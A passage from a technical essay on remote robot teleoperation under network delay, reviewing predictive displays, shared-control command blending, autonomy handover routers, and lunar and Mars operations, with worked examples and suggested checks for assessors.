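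The twin in Qingdao contained no tissue, so the surgeon still saw the patient's body after a delay. *AI solutions for overcoming delays in telesurgery and telementoring* describes a more radical design that sends occasional updates on the positions of detected objects instead of continuous video. The surgeon works in a virtual scene built from those positions. This greatly reduces network traffic, but an object the detector misses may never appear in the scene. *RoboTwin* (2025) proposes a second twin to protect against the operator's mistakes. A model would then influence the commands as well as the picture.

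### Predicted video

Generative video models can predict the whole picture, including other people's movements. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, tested five publicly available models on simulated driving. Each model predicted the next eight frames, or about half a second of video. To keep up with the video, a model had to produce each frame within 0.067 seconds. The fastest model took 1.3 seconds, and its pictures were too inaccurate to use. The most accurate took more than 3 seconds.

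Khalil and Kwon ran the models without adapting them to driving or optimizing their speed, so the results don't rule out a purpose-built system. No operator drove with the predictions. Khalil and Kwon also didn't compare them with leaving the last real frame on the screen, so the benchmark can't show whether any of the predictions would have been better than delayed video.

Even a fast and accurate model cannot predict something it has no evidence for. Zhang, Gurumadaiah and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Video Prediction*, call this "Novel-Object Blindness". They tested a predictor on recorded street scenes under conditions measured on real 5G networks. In one scene, a white car crossed in front of the camera car during an interruption, but the predicted video continued smoothly without showing it.

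Their remedy uses a detector on the vehicle. When a new object comes into view, the vehicle sends the object's outline, which takes about 2 kilobytes instead of the 100 needed for a full frame. An image generator paints an object into the frames the predictor uses, and the prediction continues from there. The average time before a new object appeared on the screen fell from 500 milliseconds to 275. The 500 millisecond average is doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues also give a range of 500 to 900 milliseconds, and an average can equal the minimum only if every value is the same.

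In the earlier braking example, the obstacle took 0.2 seconds to appear on the operator's screen, and the vehicle stopped after 23 meters. With a 0.5-second delay it would stop after 26 meters, and with a 0.275-second delay after just under 24. The remedy would recover most of the lost distance, provided the detector recognized the object. The operator would then see a generated image of the object at its measured position.

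### What the operator can still choose

The operator arguably remains in control, because the machine moves only as the operator commands. Wang and colleagues present this as a safety benefit of their replay, which never selects an action on its own. The same argument would not apply to software that completed a surgeon's motion during an outage. A good prediction can also restore some of the control lost to delay, because it lets the operator place a tool accurately without stopping after every movement.

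But the operator's commands depend on what the operator believes about the scene, and some of those beliefs come from the model's prediction. A remote driver watching the predicted street could not have decided whether to brake for the white car, because it wasn't on the screen. A log could correctly show that the driver gave every command, even though the driver had no choice about the collision.

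Raw video misrepresents the present too. If the vehicle is moving at 10 meters per second and the video is half a second old, a parked car ahead looks 5 meters farther away than it is. A car that pulled out 0.3 seconds ago is missing from both the delayed video and the prediction. Prediction can correct the distance to the parked car without making the missing car any harder to see. If the only test is how closely the picture matches the present, a good prediction is better than raw video.

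This reply doesn't address whether the operator can recognize and allow for the error. Delayed video is only out of date, so an operator who knows its age can slow down or wait, as the operators in the MIT experiments did. Smooth predicted video also hides an interruption that a frozen picture would make obvious. A generative model can lose or distort things that the camera recorded, which delay alone never does.

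Whether a twin gives the surgeon control over a decision depends on what the surgeon needs to know to make it. The surgeon gains control over moving an instrument through open space, because that depends mainly on where the instrument is, and a twin can predict that well from the surgeon's own commands. Deciding where to cut depends on where the tissue is, which the twin in Qingdao didn't predict, so the surgeon still has to work from delayed video.

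In the most extreme case, the operator sees only the model. In a simulation of this setup, nine people drove a virtual copy of a robot through a virtual copy of its surroundings. The "real" robot, also simulated, treated the copy's position as a moving destination and found its own way there, avoiding obstacles that the copy could pass through. For comparison, the participants also used direct control and a shared mode in which the robot steered around obstacles.

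Participants felt more strongly that the robot was following their will when they drove the virtual copy than in either of the other modes, even though the robot was choosing its own path. They also finished sooner, but their times covered only the virtual drive, not the real robot's arrival. Nine people are too few to establish how common the effect is, but the experiment does show that operators can feel more in control under what amounts to supervisory control than when they control the robot directly. An operator's confidence that they are in control is therefore poor evidence that they are.

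### What to inspect

A system can check each prediction against the measurement that arrives one delay later, so it can keep a continuous record of its errors. The log should store each prediction with the moment it refers to and the measurement for that moment. An assessor can then find the error at each prediction length, including the worst cases, and compare it with the clearance the task allows. A 2-millimeter error may be acceptable when moving a peg but dangerous beside an artery.

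The log needs to count missing, misplaced and invented objects separately and record how long each error lasted, because average picture error does not reliably reflect these mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues restored missing objects to the video, several standard measures of picture quality became slightly worse. One of the models that Khalil and Kwon tested became more accurate by the pixel measure as its pictures drifted toward a generic scene.

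The display should also let the operator tell predicted content from measured content. The distinction is obvious when a wire-frame arm is drawn over real video, but not when the whole frame is generated. At a minimum, the screen should show the age of the last real image and mark anything a generator has added. A useful test is to pause the display at random and ask operators which parts they could safely rely on.

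The last check is how the system responds when measurements disagree with the prediction. The screen might jump to the new picture, blend into it gradually or return to delayed video, while the machine slows, stops or carries on. A gradual blend looks better but leaves the operator acting on a known error for longer. If the system replays stored commands, the designer has to specify how large a discrepancy cancels the replay. An assessor can test all of this by interrupting the link, moving an object into the machine's path, and measuring how long the operator still sees a clear path and how far the machine travels in that time.

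## When the machine's command is mixed with the operator's

An operator can see an accurate picture and respond in time, and the machine may still carry out something other than what the operator commanded. In many shared-control systems, the onboard system computes a command of its own, and the machine executes a weighted average of the two:

executed command = (1 − β) × operator's command + β × machine's command

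The blending weight β is the fraction of the final command that comes from the onboard system. At 0 the operator has direct control, and at 1 the operator's command has no effect. Suppose β is 0.3, the operator commands a robot arm to move forward at 10 centimeters per second, and the onboard system commands it to move left at the same speed, toward a cup. The resulting motion, which neither of them commanded, is 7 centimeters per second forward and 3 to the left, about 23 degrees off the operator's course.

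Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 research papers from 2020 to 2024, 32 of which described systems that blended inputs. For any such system, the command check has to establish where the machine's command comes from, what sets β, and whether β can change while the operator is working.

### From a guess about the goal to a command

Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa gave blending its standard formulation in 2013. It has three steps:

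1. Infer the operator's goal from the movements so far.
2. Compute the motion that the machine would make toward that goal.
3. Set β and blend the two commands.

In the first step, the software usually updates the probability of each possible goal. Suppose two cups stand on a table and the software starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The operator moves slightly left, which is three times as likely if the goal is the left cup as if it is the right. The probability for the left cup rises to 0.75, and a second such movement raises it to 0.9. If the operator was only steering around a bottle to reach the right cup, the software now assigns a high probability to the wrong cup, and β determines how strongly it pulls the arm toward that cup.

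Designers often set β by rule of thumb. *User-customizable Shared Control* (2024) notes that some systems keep it fixed while others update it according to safety, fluency or confidence, and that the right balance remains an open problem.

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2018), in *Shared autonomy via hindsight optimization for teleoperation and teaming*, objected to the order of the steps. Most earlier systems predicted the goal with high confidence and only then helped, but a confident prediction may not be possible. Their alternative is to keep every goal in play and choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

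expected cost of an action = sum over all goals of (probability of the goal × cost of reaching it after that action)

If both cups stand on a distant shelf, moving toward the shelf helps whichever one the operator wants. A system that waited for a confident prediction would give no help for most of the trip. Acting before the prediction is confident, however, favors the likelier cup early. If the system gives the left cup a probability of 0.75 and the right cup 0.25, the action with the best expected result leans toward the left, so an operator who wants the right cup has to push against the assistance from the start.

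Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, made the uncertainty itself set the weight. Twenty people used a game controller and a camera view to pick items from a bin. The software estimated which of six items each person wanted from the arm's movement and the person's gaze. It then calculated the entropy of those probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, and divided it by the largest possible value. In effect,

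β = 1 − entropy / maximum entropy

The formula gives these weights for some possible states of belief:

| Probabilities for the six items | β |
|---|---|
| All equal | 0 |
| One at 0.5, five at 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Two at 0.5, four at 0 | 0.61 |
| One at 0.9, five at 0.02 | 0.73 |

When the software has ruled out four items and rates the remaining two as equally likely to be the one the operator wants, its command still gets 61 percent of the weight. Because the software minimizes the squared distance to the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities, it pulls the arm toward the midpoint between the two items, where there may be nothing to pick up. The operator's next movement or glance would normally break the tie.

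The average weight was 0.68, against 0.23 for a comparison method that assisted only near a preset target. A pick took 4.4 seconds instead of 11.2. Participants still rated their control about the same with both methods. The software took an average of 2.6 seconds to reach 90 percent confidence in the target, so its prediction was still uncertain for much of a typical pick. The experiment added no delay and had no condition without assistance, so it doesn't show how the method compares with direct control.

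### Blending with a pretrained model

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot motions. Because the instruction states the goal, the software does not have to infer it from the operator's movements. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) blended such a model's commands with those of 14 people in simulation, 13 of whom also used a real robot arm.

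They compared three rules for the moments when the operator was moving the controls. One fixed β at 0.5. Another set it to 0, so that the operator's command replaced the model's, which amounts to traded control. The last made β depend on agreement:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−6c))

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the two commands. β is 0.998 when they point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and 0.002 when they are opposed. The model's command therefore gets nearly all the weight when the operator pushes in the same direction and almost none when the operator pushes the other way.

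| Method | Success in simulation | Success with the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Operator alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| β fixed at 0.5 | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| β set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Operator's command replaces the model's | 65.5% | 77.4% |

On the real arm, every combination did far better than either the person or the model alone. This is good evidence that a person and a model can make up for each other's failures, even when the model by itself is nearly useless.

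Under all three rules, β, the weight on the model's command, went to 1 whenever the operator's controls were still. When the weight was nominally fixed at 0.5, people moved the real arm's controls only 45 percent of the time, so β averaged about 0.77. The model therefore had much more influence than the nominal setting implies.

Delay could make this worse. The link to the arm added only about 15 milliseconds, but operators facing long delays tend to move, stop and wait for the picture to update. Suppose an operator moves for 1 second and then waits 3.4 seconds. If the rule lets the machine act whenever the operator is still, the machine would act alone 77 percent of the time, while the operator was waiting to see what had happened.

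### How delay raises the machine's part

Costi, Scimeca and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Analysis of Model-Based Predictive Shared Control for Delayed Operation*, recorded the machine's weight rising with delay although nobody changed a setting. Five people used two keys to lower a touch sensor onto a block, then judged from a map of its readings whether the block was hard or soft. The readings arrived 0, 2 or 4 seconds late. Participants did ten trials at each delay in each of four modes, 600 trials in all:

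- the operator moved the sensor and saw only the delayed readings;
- the operator moved the sensor and also saw predicted readings;
- the operator and the robot both moved the sensor;
- the robot moved the sensor, and the operator only gave the answer.

In the shared mode, the software picked a height at which the readings should be informative and drove the sensor toward it. Its weight depended on how uncertain its stored readings for that height were:

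β = (largest uncertainty − current uncertainty) / largest uncertainty

As readings accumulated, the uncertainty fell and β rose. Costi and colleagues think delay sped this up by causing operators to make mistakes. Operators who saw a contact late repeatedly pushed too far and pulled back too far. This moved the sensor through more heights, which gave the software more data and therefore more weight. A longer trial could also raise the average β, because β tends to grow as the sensor stays near its target.

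When operators worked alone, their accuracy was 90 percent without delay and fell quickly as delay increased. Accuracy in the robot's mode stayed between 80 and 85 percent, while accuracy in the shared mode appeared to improve with delay. That improvement may be due to practice, since everyone did the shared mode last and the delays in increasing order. The setup also avoided some difficulties of a real link, because commands traveled without added delay and the software always had the sensor's current position. The experiment shows how the weight can rise without anyone deciding to raise it, but with five people and a one-dimensional task, it can't establish how much the weight would rise elsewhere.

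Some designers deliberately increase the machine's share of control as delay grows. *Enhancing Shared Autonomy in Teleoperation under Network Delay* (Güleçyüz, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gradually learns a task from the operator's demonstrations. Its arbitration rule weighs confidence in the learned behavior against confidence in the operator, and lowers confidence in the operator as delay grows.

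The same system allows for delay when it infers the operator's goal. If the arm has already passed to the left of a cup but the operator's picture still shows the arm on the right, the operator will keep pushing left. Software that compares this push with the arm's present position might infer a goal farther left, so the system has to compare the push with what the operator saw. In a test with 12 people, goal prediction, task performance and the quality of the learned behavior all improved. Those results support the method as a whole, but they don't measure how much weight each operator's commands lost.

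Chen, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Shared Autonomy in Bilateral Teleoperation*, adjusted the level of autonomy continuously as delay and jitter changed. A rule like this needs a stated upper limit on the machine's weight, β, because if β can reach 1, a bad enough link removes the operator from the motion altogether, even while commands are still arriving. Pappas, Chiou and colleagues (2020), in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots*, also recommend giving the robot more weight when the link is poor. They suggest keeping the operator's weight between 0.3 and 0.7, but they based this range on informal observation.

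### A fixed weight over a changing link

Fixing β prevents the weight from drifting, but one contribution can still be more out of date than the other. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network* (Kokkinis, Hernandez Herranz and Zhang, 2026), one trained operator steered a simulated spaceship over a live 5G network. The operator had to pass through gates and avoid an invisible "water zone", which could be detected only from forces on the hand controller.

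A software agent ran alongside the simulation, on the far side of the network from the operator. With β at 0.5, the ship executed

0.5 × operator's latest available command + 0.5 × agent's current command

The agent acted on the ship's present state. The operator responded to a picture and forces sent over the network, and the operator's command then had to cross the network in the other direction. The operator completed 104 sessions, 57 of them with the agent.

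| Network | Median network round trip | Average time, operator alone | Average time with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncongested | 15 ms | 40.3 s | 33.5 s |
| Congested | 113 ms | 45.4 s | 36.1 s |
| Congested, operator's traffic given priority | 16 ms | 39.5 s | 33.4 s |

The agent also cut the time spent in the water zone by about 40 percent. It saved 9.3 seconds on the congested network and 6.8 seconds on the uncongested one, so most of the benefit came from its skill at the task rather than from compensating for delay. The remaining 2.5 seconds might reflect the agent's more current information, but that difference is only suggestive because the study had a single operator and ran its blocks of sessions in a nonrandom order.

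Kokkinis and colleagues chose an equal weight of 0.5 as a neutral setting that preserves "substantial operator authority". But the operator and the agent had different information. The agent trained on courses without gates and sensed only speed and force, so it could detect a gate only by hitting it. Near a gate, half of every command therefore came from software that had no information about the gate's location. In the water zone, the agent had the advantage because it sensed the forces before the operator did. The equal weight thus gave the operator too little influence near gates and late influence in the water zone.

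### Why stability favors the machine

A simple model, offered here as an illustration, shows why designers are drawn to high values of β. Let x be the machine's distance from a target. The onboard system corrects the present error, while the operator corrects the error as it was T seconds ago. Both correct at the same rate, k:

x′(t) = −βk·x(t) − (1 − β)k·x(t − T)

The left side is the speed at which the error changes. With β at 0, this is the steering loop described earlier, with k in place of the crossover frequency and T again the delay around the whole loop, so it is stable only if T is less than π/(2k). For β between 0 and 0.5, the longest stable delay is

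arccos(−β/(1 − β)) / (k√(1 − 2β))

With k at 2 per second, the limits are:

| β | Longest stable delay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 s |
| 0.1 | 0.94 s |
| 0.25 | 1.35 s |
| 0.4 | 2.57 s |
| 0.5 or more | no limit |

Giving the machine a quarter of the command increases the tolerable delay by 72 percent. If the machine has at least half the command, the swings die out however late the operator's corrections are, because the machine's immediate correction is at least as strong as the operator's late one. An engineer who needed only stability over an unpredictable link would therefore give the machine at least half the command.

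The model assumes that the operator and the onboard system are aiming at the same point and that the onboard system measures its position perfectly. If a sensor error puts the onboard system's target 10 centimeters to the right of the operator's, the machine settles β × 10 centimeters to the right of the operator's target, which is 5 centimeters at β = 0.5 and 7.5 at β = 0.75. A larger β steadies the machine but also makes this error harder to correct, because the operator has to aim 10 centimeters to the left of the real target at β = 0.5 and 30 at β = 0.75.

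### Events that end before the operator can respond

β has a different meaning over short periods. Suppose something knocks the machine 10 centimeters off target while T is 0.5 seconds and k is 2. For the first half second, the operator's commands still respond to the scene before the knock. With β at 0.25, the error falls to 7.8 centimeters in that time. The onboard system has made the whole correction of 2.2 centimeters, although its nominal weight is one-quarter. With β at 0.1 it would have corrected just under 1 centimeter, and again the operator would have contributed nothing.

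When an event is shorter than the operator's full response time, the machine makes the entire correction, regardless of the value of β. Lowering β weakens the correction but gives the operator no control over it.

In the earlier braking example, the onboard system could stop the vehicle within 12 meters and the operator within 23. Suppose the vehicle averages their braking commands with β at 0.5. The onboard system starts to brake after 0.2 seconds, but the vehicle brakes at half strength until the operator's command arrives at 1.3 seconds, because the operator isn't braking yet. The vehicle then brakes fully and stops after about 17 meters in total. It would hit an obstacle 15 meters ahead at about 4 meters per second, whereas the onboard system alone would have stopped it 3 meters short of the obstacle.

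Averaging the two commands is therefore a poor way to preserve human authority in an emergency that the operator cannot respond to in time, because it weakens the braking without giving the operator any choice. In such cases, a designer would do better to let the onboard system brake fully and to say openly that the system makes the decision.

### When the two commands conflict

If the operator and the onboard system both command full speed in opposite directions, the machine moves in the operator's direction at

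(1 − β) − β = 1 − 2β

of full speed. At β = 0.25 it moves at half speed. At 0.5 the commands cancel and it doesn't move. At 0.75 it moves at half speed in the direction the operator is trying to avoid, and pushing harder does nothing because the control is already at its limit.

Zhou and colleagues saw the effect in their simulated tasks. One task required sustained motion in the direction opposite to the model's, and they think this is probably why the fixed weight of 0.5 didn't reduce workload there. It also didn't improve success over direct control. Over a delayed link, an operator would have to wait for the picture to learn that the robot had not moved, and might then have trouble telling whether the command had been canceled or lost.

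In the illustrative model, the system is stable at every delay only if β is at least 0.5. But the operator can overpower an opposing full-speed command from the machine only if β is below 0.5. No fixed β allows both when the operator and the machine have equal command ranges, as they did in the experiments by Costi and colleagues and by Kokkinis and colleagues. The designer has to limit the delay at which the system may operate, let β vary, or give the operator a separate way to override the blend.

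The agreement rule, which lowers β when the commands disagree, solves the problem over a fast link. Over a slow link, it would compare the machine's current command with an old one from the operator. Suppose a robot drifts right and the onboard system brings it back, going slightly too far left. The operator, still seeing the drift, pushes left. The onboard system now commands a move right, so the two commands oppose each other, and the rule gives almost all the weight to the operator's outdated correction. Zhou and colleagues did not test the rule under long delays, where a system using it would need to distinguish real disagreement from disagreement caused by late information.

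Blending can also combine two good commands into a bad one. If the operator steers right around a post and the software steers left, averaging the two commands steers straight into the post. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk for both of their averaging methods. *Mitigating Over-Assistance in Teleoperated Mobile Robots via Human-Centered Shared Autonomy* tries to reduce such conflicts by modeling uncertainty about both the operator's goal and how rationally they pursue it. A better model should make conflicts rarer, but the arbitration rule must still handle the rest.

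An assessor can test for this by making the onboard system pursue one target while the operator commands full speed toward another, with β at the highest value the system can reach. Repeating the test at the longest permitted delay would show whether late commands change the result. The log should record the operator's command, the machine's command, the executed command and β, along with the time of the information each was based on. Some designs that optimize a combined cost have no explicit β, so an assessor would have to compare the logged commands.

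### The case for blending

An operator's raw command imperfectly expresses what the operator wants. Hands shake, depth is hard to judge on camera, and a delayed correction may push the machine away from where the operator intended. If software removes such errors, the machine's motion can match the operator's intention more closely than the raw command would have. Improving imperfect input was the main purpose of 111 of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed.

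In an experiment by Pappas and colleagues, three expert operators drove a robot through a simulated disaster site with a 1-second command delay and a slow video feed. When the operators' and software's commands were weighted equally, the average run took 158 seconds instead of 205, and collisions fell from 2.8 per run to 0.25. Three people driving in simulation are a small sample. But the software only avoided obstacles and had no destination of its own, so the operators gave up some control over the robot's motion while still choosing where it went. That makes it easier to argue that the software served their intentions.

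Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, went further in preserving the operator's command. Their software doesn't shrink it to make room for its own. It adds a correction of limited size:

executed command = operator's command + limited correction

Sixteen people used the system to mesh gears, insert pegs or thread nuts, with clearances of less than 1 millimeter. When someone picked up a peg, the software steadied the gripper above it but let the person decide when to grasp it. The corrections generally raised success rates and reduced completion times, and participants reported less workload. In a system like this, the maximum correction is more useful to an assessor than a blending weight, because it shows how far the machine can depart from the operator's command.

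Assistance can also make a competent operator perform worse, even when the assisting model is skilled. Sha and colleagues used simulated operators to compare their method with an older kind that steers the operator's commands toward those of an expert model. A simulated expert completed an average of 61 percent of the nut-threading task alone but only 28 percent with the expert model's help, although the simulated expert and the model had been trained on the same demonstrations.

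The argument from intention is strongest when everyone agrees on the goal. Participants in Sha's experiment were told to insert a peg, so a successful insertion was good evidence that the robot had done what they wanted. But remote work often involves choices that the software's designers did not anticipate. The spaceship agent, for example, trained with a score that put avoiding the water zone ahead of finishing quickly. If an operator had wanted to cut through a little water to save time, the agent's half of every command would have worked against that choice, and the shorter time in the water zone would have looked like an improvement.

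The operator may also value controlling the motion. Zhou and colleagues tested their methods with an experienced robot user who has quadriplegia. On the real arm, assistance cut his task times by 15.5 percent without changing his success rate, but he still ranked direct control first.

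## When the robot takes over or is sent only a goal

Blending gives the operator at least a nominal part in every motion, but under traded and supervisory control the machine acts alone for whole periods. The handover check has to establish what starts and ends those periods and what the machine may do during them. Sometimes a period starts without anyone choosing it because the operator's commands stop arriving.

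### When commands stop or grow stale

A teleoperation system usually sends commands continuously, even when the operator's hand is still. A gap in the commands therefore suggests a problem with the link, but the machine can't predict whether the problem will last a tenth of a second or an hour. So the designer has to set a timeout, which is how old the last command can get before the machine stops relying on it.

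A long timeout lets the machine keep acting on old information. In the earlier braking example, the vehicle would travel 5 meters before a 0.5-second timeout expired and another 10 while braking. A 0.1-second timeout would stop it after 11 meters instead of 15, but the vehicle would also brake whenever the network was interrupted for more than 0.1 seconds.

After the timeout, the machine can hold the last command, stop, follow a preset routine, or continue with a learned policy, which is a trained model that chooses the motions itself.

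The danger of holding the last command depends on whether it specified a position or a speed. If it gave a position, the machine goes there and stays. The robot arm in *TEAR* does this, keeping its last goal when the newest command is more than 500 milliseconds old. If the command gave a speed, the machine keeps moving, so a robot traveling at 10 centimeters per second covers 80 centimeters in an 8-second outage. Holding a position can also do harm if the operator was pressing a tool into a surface when the link failed, because the arm keeps pressing until the link returns.

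Stopping suits a robot arm above a table, but it is dangerous for a machine that must keep moving to stay safe, such as an aircraft, or one that would block others, such as a car on a railroad crossing. Stopping also requires more than cutting the power, because an arm without brakes would then drop whatever it was holding.

A preset routine helps when a machine can't safely stay where it is. A robot arm might withdraw the way it came, or an aircraft might fly to an agreed point. But the routine can be dangerous because whoever wrote it couldn't know what would be around the machine when it ran. An arm that always retracts 20 centimeters could drag along something it has gripped or hit a person who has stepped behind it.

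A learned policy can respond to the current scene and continue the task. It can also pursue the wrong object or fail in unfamiliar conditions, and nobody can correct it until the link returns. One compromise would be to let the policy take steps that the operator could later undo, but make it wait before taking irreversible ones.

The system also needs a rule for when the link returns. If the operator's hand drifts 5 centimeters during an outage, an arm that copies the hand's position will jump 5 centimeters when commands resume, unless the software first makes the operator realign. The surgical robot described earlier instead replayed the movements stored during the break.

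Whoever decides in advance how the robot will respond to an outage has authority over what happens during it. This is usually the designer, but an operator who can choose the response before each job, with the actual scene in view, keeps part of that authority.

### A rule that decides whose turn it is

An outage forces a handover, but software can also switch control while the link still works. *TEAR* (Task-Evidence Authority Routing) describes such a system. In simulation, a small robot arm had to put oranges on a plate, and a real arm had to do the same with yellow toy ducks. Either a person drove the arm remotely or a vision-language-action model at the robot's end drove it alone. A program called a router, also at the robot's end, decided which of them had control, so β in the blending formula could only be 0 or 1.

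The router used four kinds of information:

- the link's delay, jitter and packet loss;
- the positions of the arm's joints;
- whether the person or the model currently had control;
- four visual cues: whether the task was progressing, whether the scene had stopped changing, whether the gripper was engaged with its target, and whether something had gone wrong.

For three of the visual cues, a model that relates images to text compared the camera image with two written descriptions, one of the condition and one of its absence, and scored which fitted better. The fourth cue, for a scene that had stopped changing, came from comparing successive images. The cues have to be read together, because an unchanging scene can mean that the arm has finished or is stuck, and the progress cue helps tell which.

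A small neural network then predicted handovers. It had learned from recordings in which an expert switched control back and forth, and it gave a score from 0 to 1 for how closely recent conditions resembled those just before the expert switched. The score predicted only when to switch, not who should have control, so a high enough score passed control to whichever of the two didn't have it.

Two thresholds and a waiting period kept control from rapidly switching back and forth. The router switched when the score reached 0.40. It could not switch again until the score had fallen below 0.30 and 20 updates (two-thirds of a second on the real arm) had passed. If the score went from 0.45 to 0.35 and back to 0.45, control changed only once.

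These safeguards can also prevent the router from correcting a mistake. Suppose the router gives control to the operator, the link then fails, and the score never drops below 0.30. The router can't switch again, so the arm holds its last goal and neither the operator nor the model moves it.

### How well the switching worked

In the main tests, the network switched among three quality levels every 8 seconds. The best had a round-trip delay of 50 milliseconds and lost no commands, while the worst had a delay of 500 milliseconds and lost all of them. Each method had ten runs in each setting. The times below are averages for successful runs.

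| Method | Success, simulation | Time, simulation | Success, real arm | Time, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 90% | 15.3 s | 100% | 28.3 s |
| Model only | 60% | 33.4 s | 50% | 59.5 s |
| Router | 90% | 45.2 s | 90% | 63.7 s |

With the router, people drove 19.8 percent of control steps in simulation and 27.4 percent on the real arm, but the runs took much longer. Multiplying these shares by the average run times gives roughly 9 seconds of human driving per run in simulation and 17 on the real arm, compared with 15 and 28 for a person working without the router. The router therefore reduced human driving time by about 40 percent, which is less than the 70 to 80 percent reduction in people's share of control steps.

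Continuous teleoperation was also at least as successful as the router and more than twice as fast, even on this poor network. The operator could wait out an interruption while the arm held still, which would not work for a task that can't pause. The average simulated run with a person in control also lasted less than two 8-second network periods, so some of those runs may have largely missed the worst conditions.

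Ten runs per setting are too few to estimate success rates precisely. The router succeeded in 9 of 10 runs in each setting, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 98 percent by the method *TEAR* uses. The model's intervals are 24 to 76 percent for 5 successes in 10 and 31 to 83 percent for 6 in 10, so they overlap with the router's in both settings. When the settings are pooled, the router has 18 successes in 20 and the model has 11 in 20. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 times in 100. The router probably improves on the model alone, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain, and these results can't show that the router is as reliable as a person.

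The predictor did poorly in a separate test on ten recorded simulation runs. The expert switched control seven times, and the predictor correctly predicted two of those switches, a recall of 0.286. Its other four predictions matched no switch by the expert. The test was strict, since a prediction counted only if it fell within five updates of the expert's switch, or less than a tenth of a second. A handover half a second late might still have been useful. Even so, the result gives little reason to think the router reproduces the expert's judgment about when to switch.

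The system also seems to have better grounds for taking control from the person than for giving it back. In the recordings from the real arm, delay, jitter and packet loss all rose significantly before the expert gave control to the model, but none of the visual cues changed significantly before the expert took it back. Timing may be part of the problem, because the visual cues updated only every two-thirds of a second, while the predictor in the simulation test used about a quarter of a second of history. Most of those histories therefore contained no new visual information.

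People supervised the ten runs on the real arm. The router made 18 switches, and the supervisors made four more by hand, in two of the runs. The 90 percent success rate therefore reflects the router and its supervisors together. If those two runs succeeded only because someone stepped in, the router alone would have succeeded in seven of ten.

### The authority of the switching rule

Only the router can end the operator's or the model's turn controlling the arm. An operator who is handling a difficult grasp well can lose control of the arm because the network has slowed down. That decision depends on an expert's past habits, thresholds that the designers chose, and the router's estimate of current conditions. A log showing that a person drove 27.4 percent of the steps doesn't show who decided which steps the person would get.

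A good reason to put this power at the robot's end is that the operator's approval could not arrive while the link was down, which is when the robot most needs to act alone. But the operator could approve some handovers in advance, for example by letting the model carry objects but not release them. The router would then control only the timing of a handover, within the limits the operator had set on what the model may do.

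Getting control back also takes time. If the round-trip delay is 0.5 seconds and the operator needs 1.0 seconds to take in the situation, the operator nominally has control after a switch but can't affect the machine for 1.5 seconds. An assessor should find out what the machine does in that interval, whether the operator can refuse or demand a switch, and whether such a request has to travel over the same failing link.

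### Assembling a lander from Earth

When the delay is several seconds, frequent handovers make little sense, and designers usually have the operator send goals or plans instead. Dinc, Heidersberger and colleagues (2026), in *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly*, describe a system for building on the Moon, where the round-trip delay is at least about 3 seconds and can reach 10. They tested it on Earth between two institutions about 760 kilometers apart, using software to raise the round-trip delay from about 21 milliseconds to 3 seconds.

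The robot's task was to attach an aluminum rail to a mock-up of a lunar lander. Engineers divided the task into four skills: picking up the rail, lifting it off the ground, placing it against the lander and pressing it into two clips. They taught each skill with five demonstrations over a link without added delay. The software stored the motions and forces relative to a start point and a goal point, so the robot could adapt when the objects were in different positions.

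At the remote site, the robot located the objects with a camera on its wrist and ran the skills in order. Its position estimates were off by up to 1.6 centimeters, so near the target it used the camera to correct its aim as it moved, without waiting for the operator.

The operator could still intervene in three ways. Before a skill ran, a headset could show its planned path, and the operator could move the start or goal point and watch a virtual robot try the new version. While the skill ran, the operator could push the hand controller to blend in a correction. If the skill failed, the operator could take direct control of the arm, with force feedback. Software then tracked the energy passing through the link and added damping whenever the delay would otherwise have made the controls bounce or vibrate.

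Dinc and colleagues write that the operator can take over at any point in a skill. The operator can send the command at any point, but the arm keeps moving until it arrives. If the arm moves at 2 centimeters per second, the operator needs 1 second to recognize a problem, and the delay adds 3 seconds, the arm moves 8 centimeters before the correction arrives. That much movement may be acceptable while the arm is lifting a rail, but not while it is forcing the rail into a misaligned clip.

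The blending rule may also let the skill undo the operator's correction. The rule weights the operator's input according to how fast the hand controller is moving, so the skill resumes whenever the operator stops to wait for the picture, as the model did in the blending experiments described earlier.

The preview before execution is therefore the operator's best chance to choose the motion, because it has no deadline. The preview is unfinished, and Dinc and colleagues still plan to connect it to the reconstruction of the remote scene. The operator also has to recognize failures, since software that detects a problem and stops or asks for help is only a suggested extension. The paper gives no success rates for the assembly, so it shows how such a system could divide the work but not how well that division performs.

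### Driving on Mars

On Mars, the delay rules out even this kind of correction. Perseverance can follow the engineers' plan in several modes. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the distance driven in each mode up to December 11, 2025.

| Mode | What the rover does about a hazard ahead | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Finds a way around it | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Stops | 0.6% |
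| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth regardless | 23.4% |

The same paper says that the rover has done over 90 percent of its driving autonomously. The figure is that high because it rests on a broad definition of "autonomous". *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) includes drives in which the rover mapped the terrain but followed the path sent from Earth without using the map. Such drives made up 15.3 percent of the distance in September 2024. Without them, the autonomous share would have been about 76 percent instead of 91.

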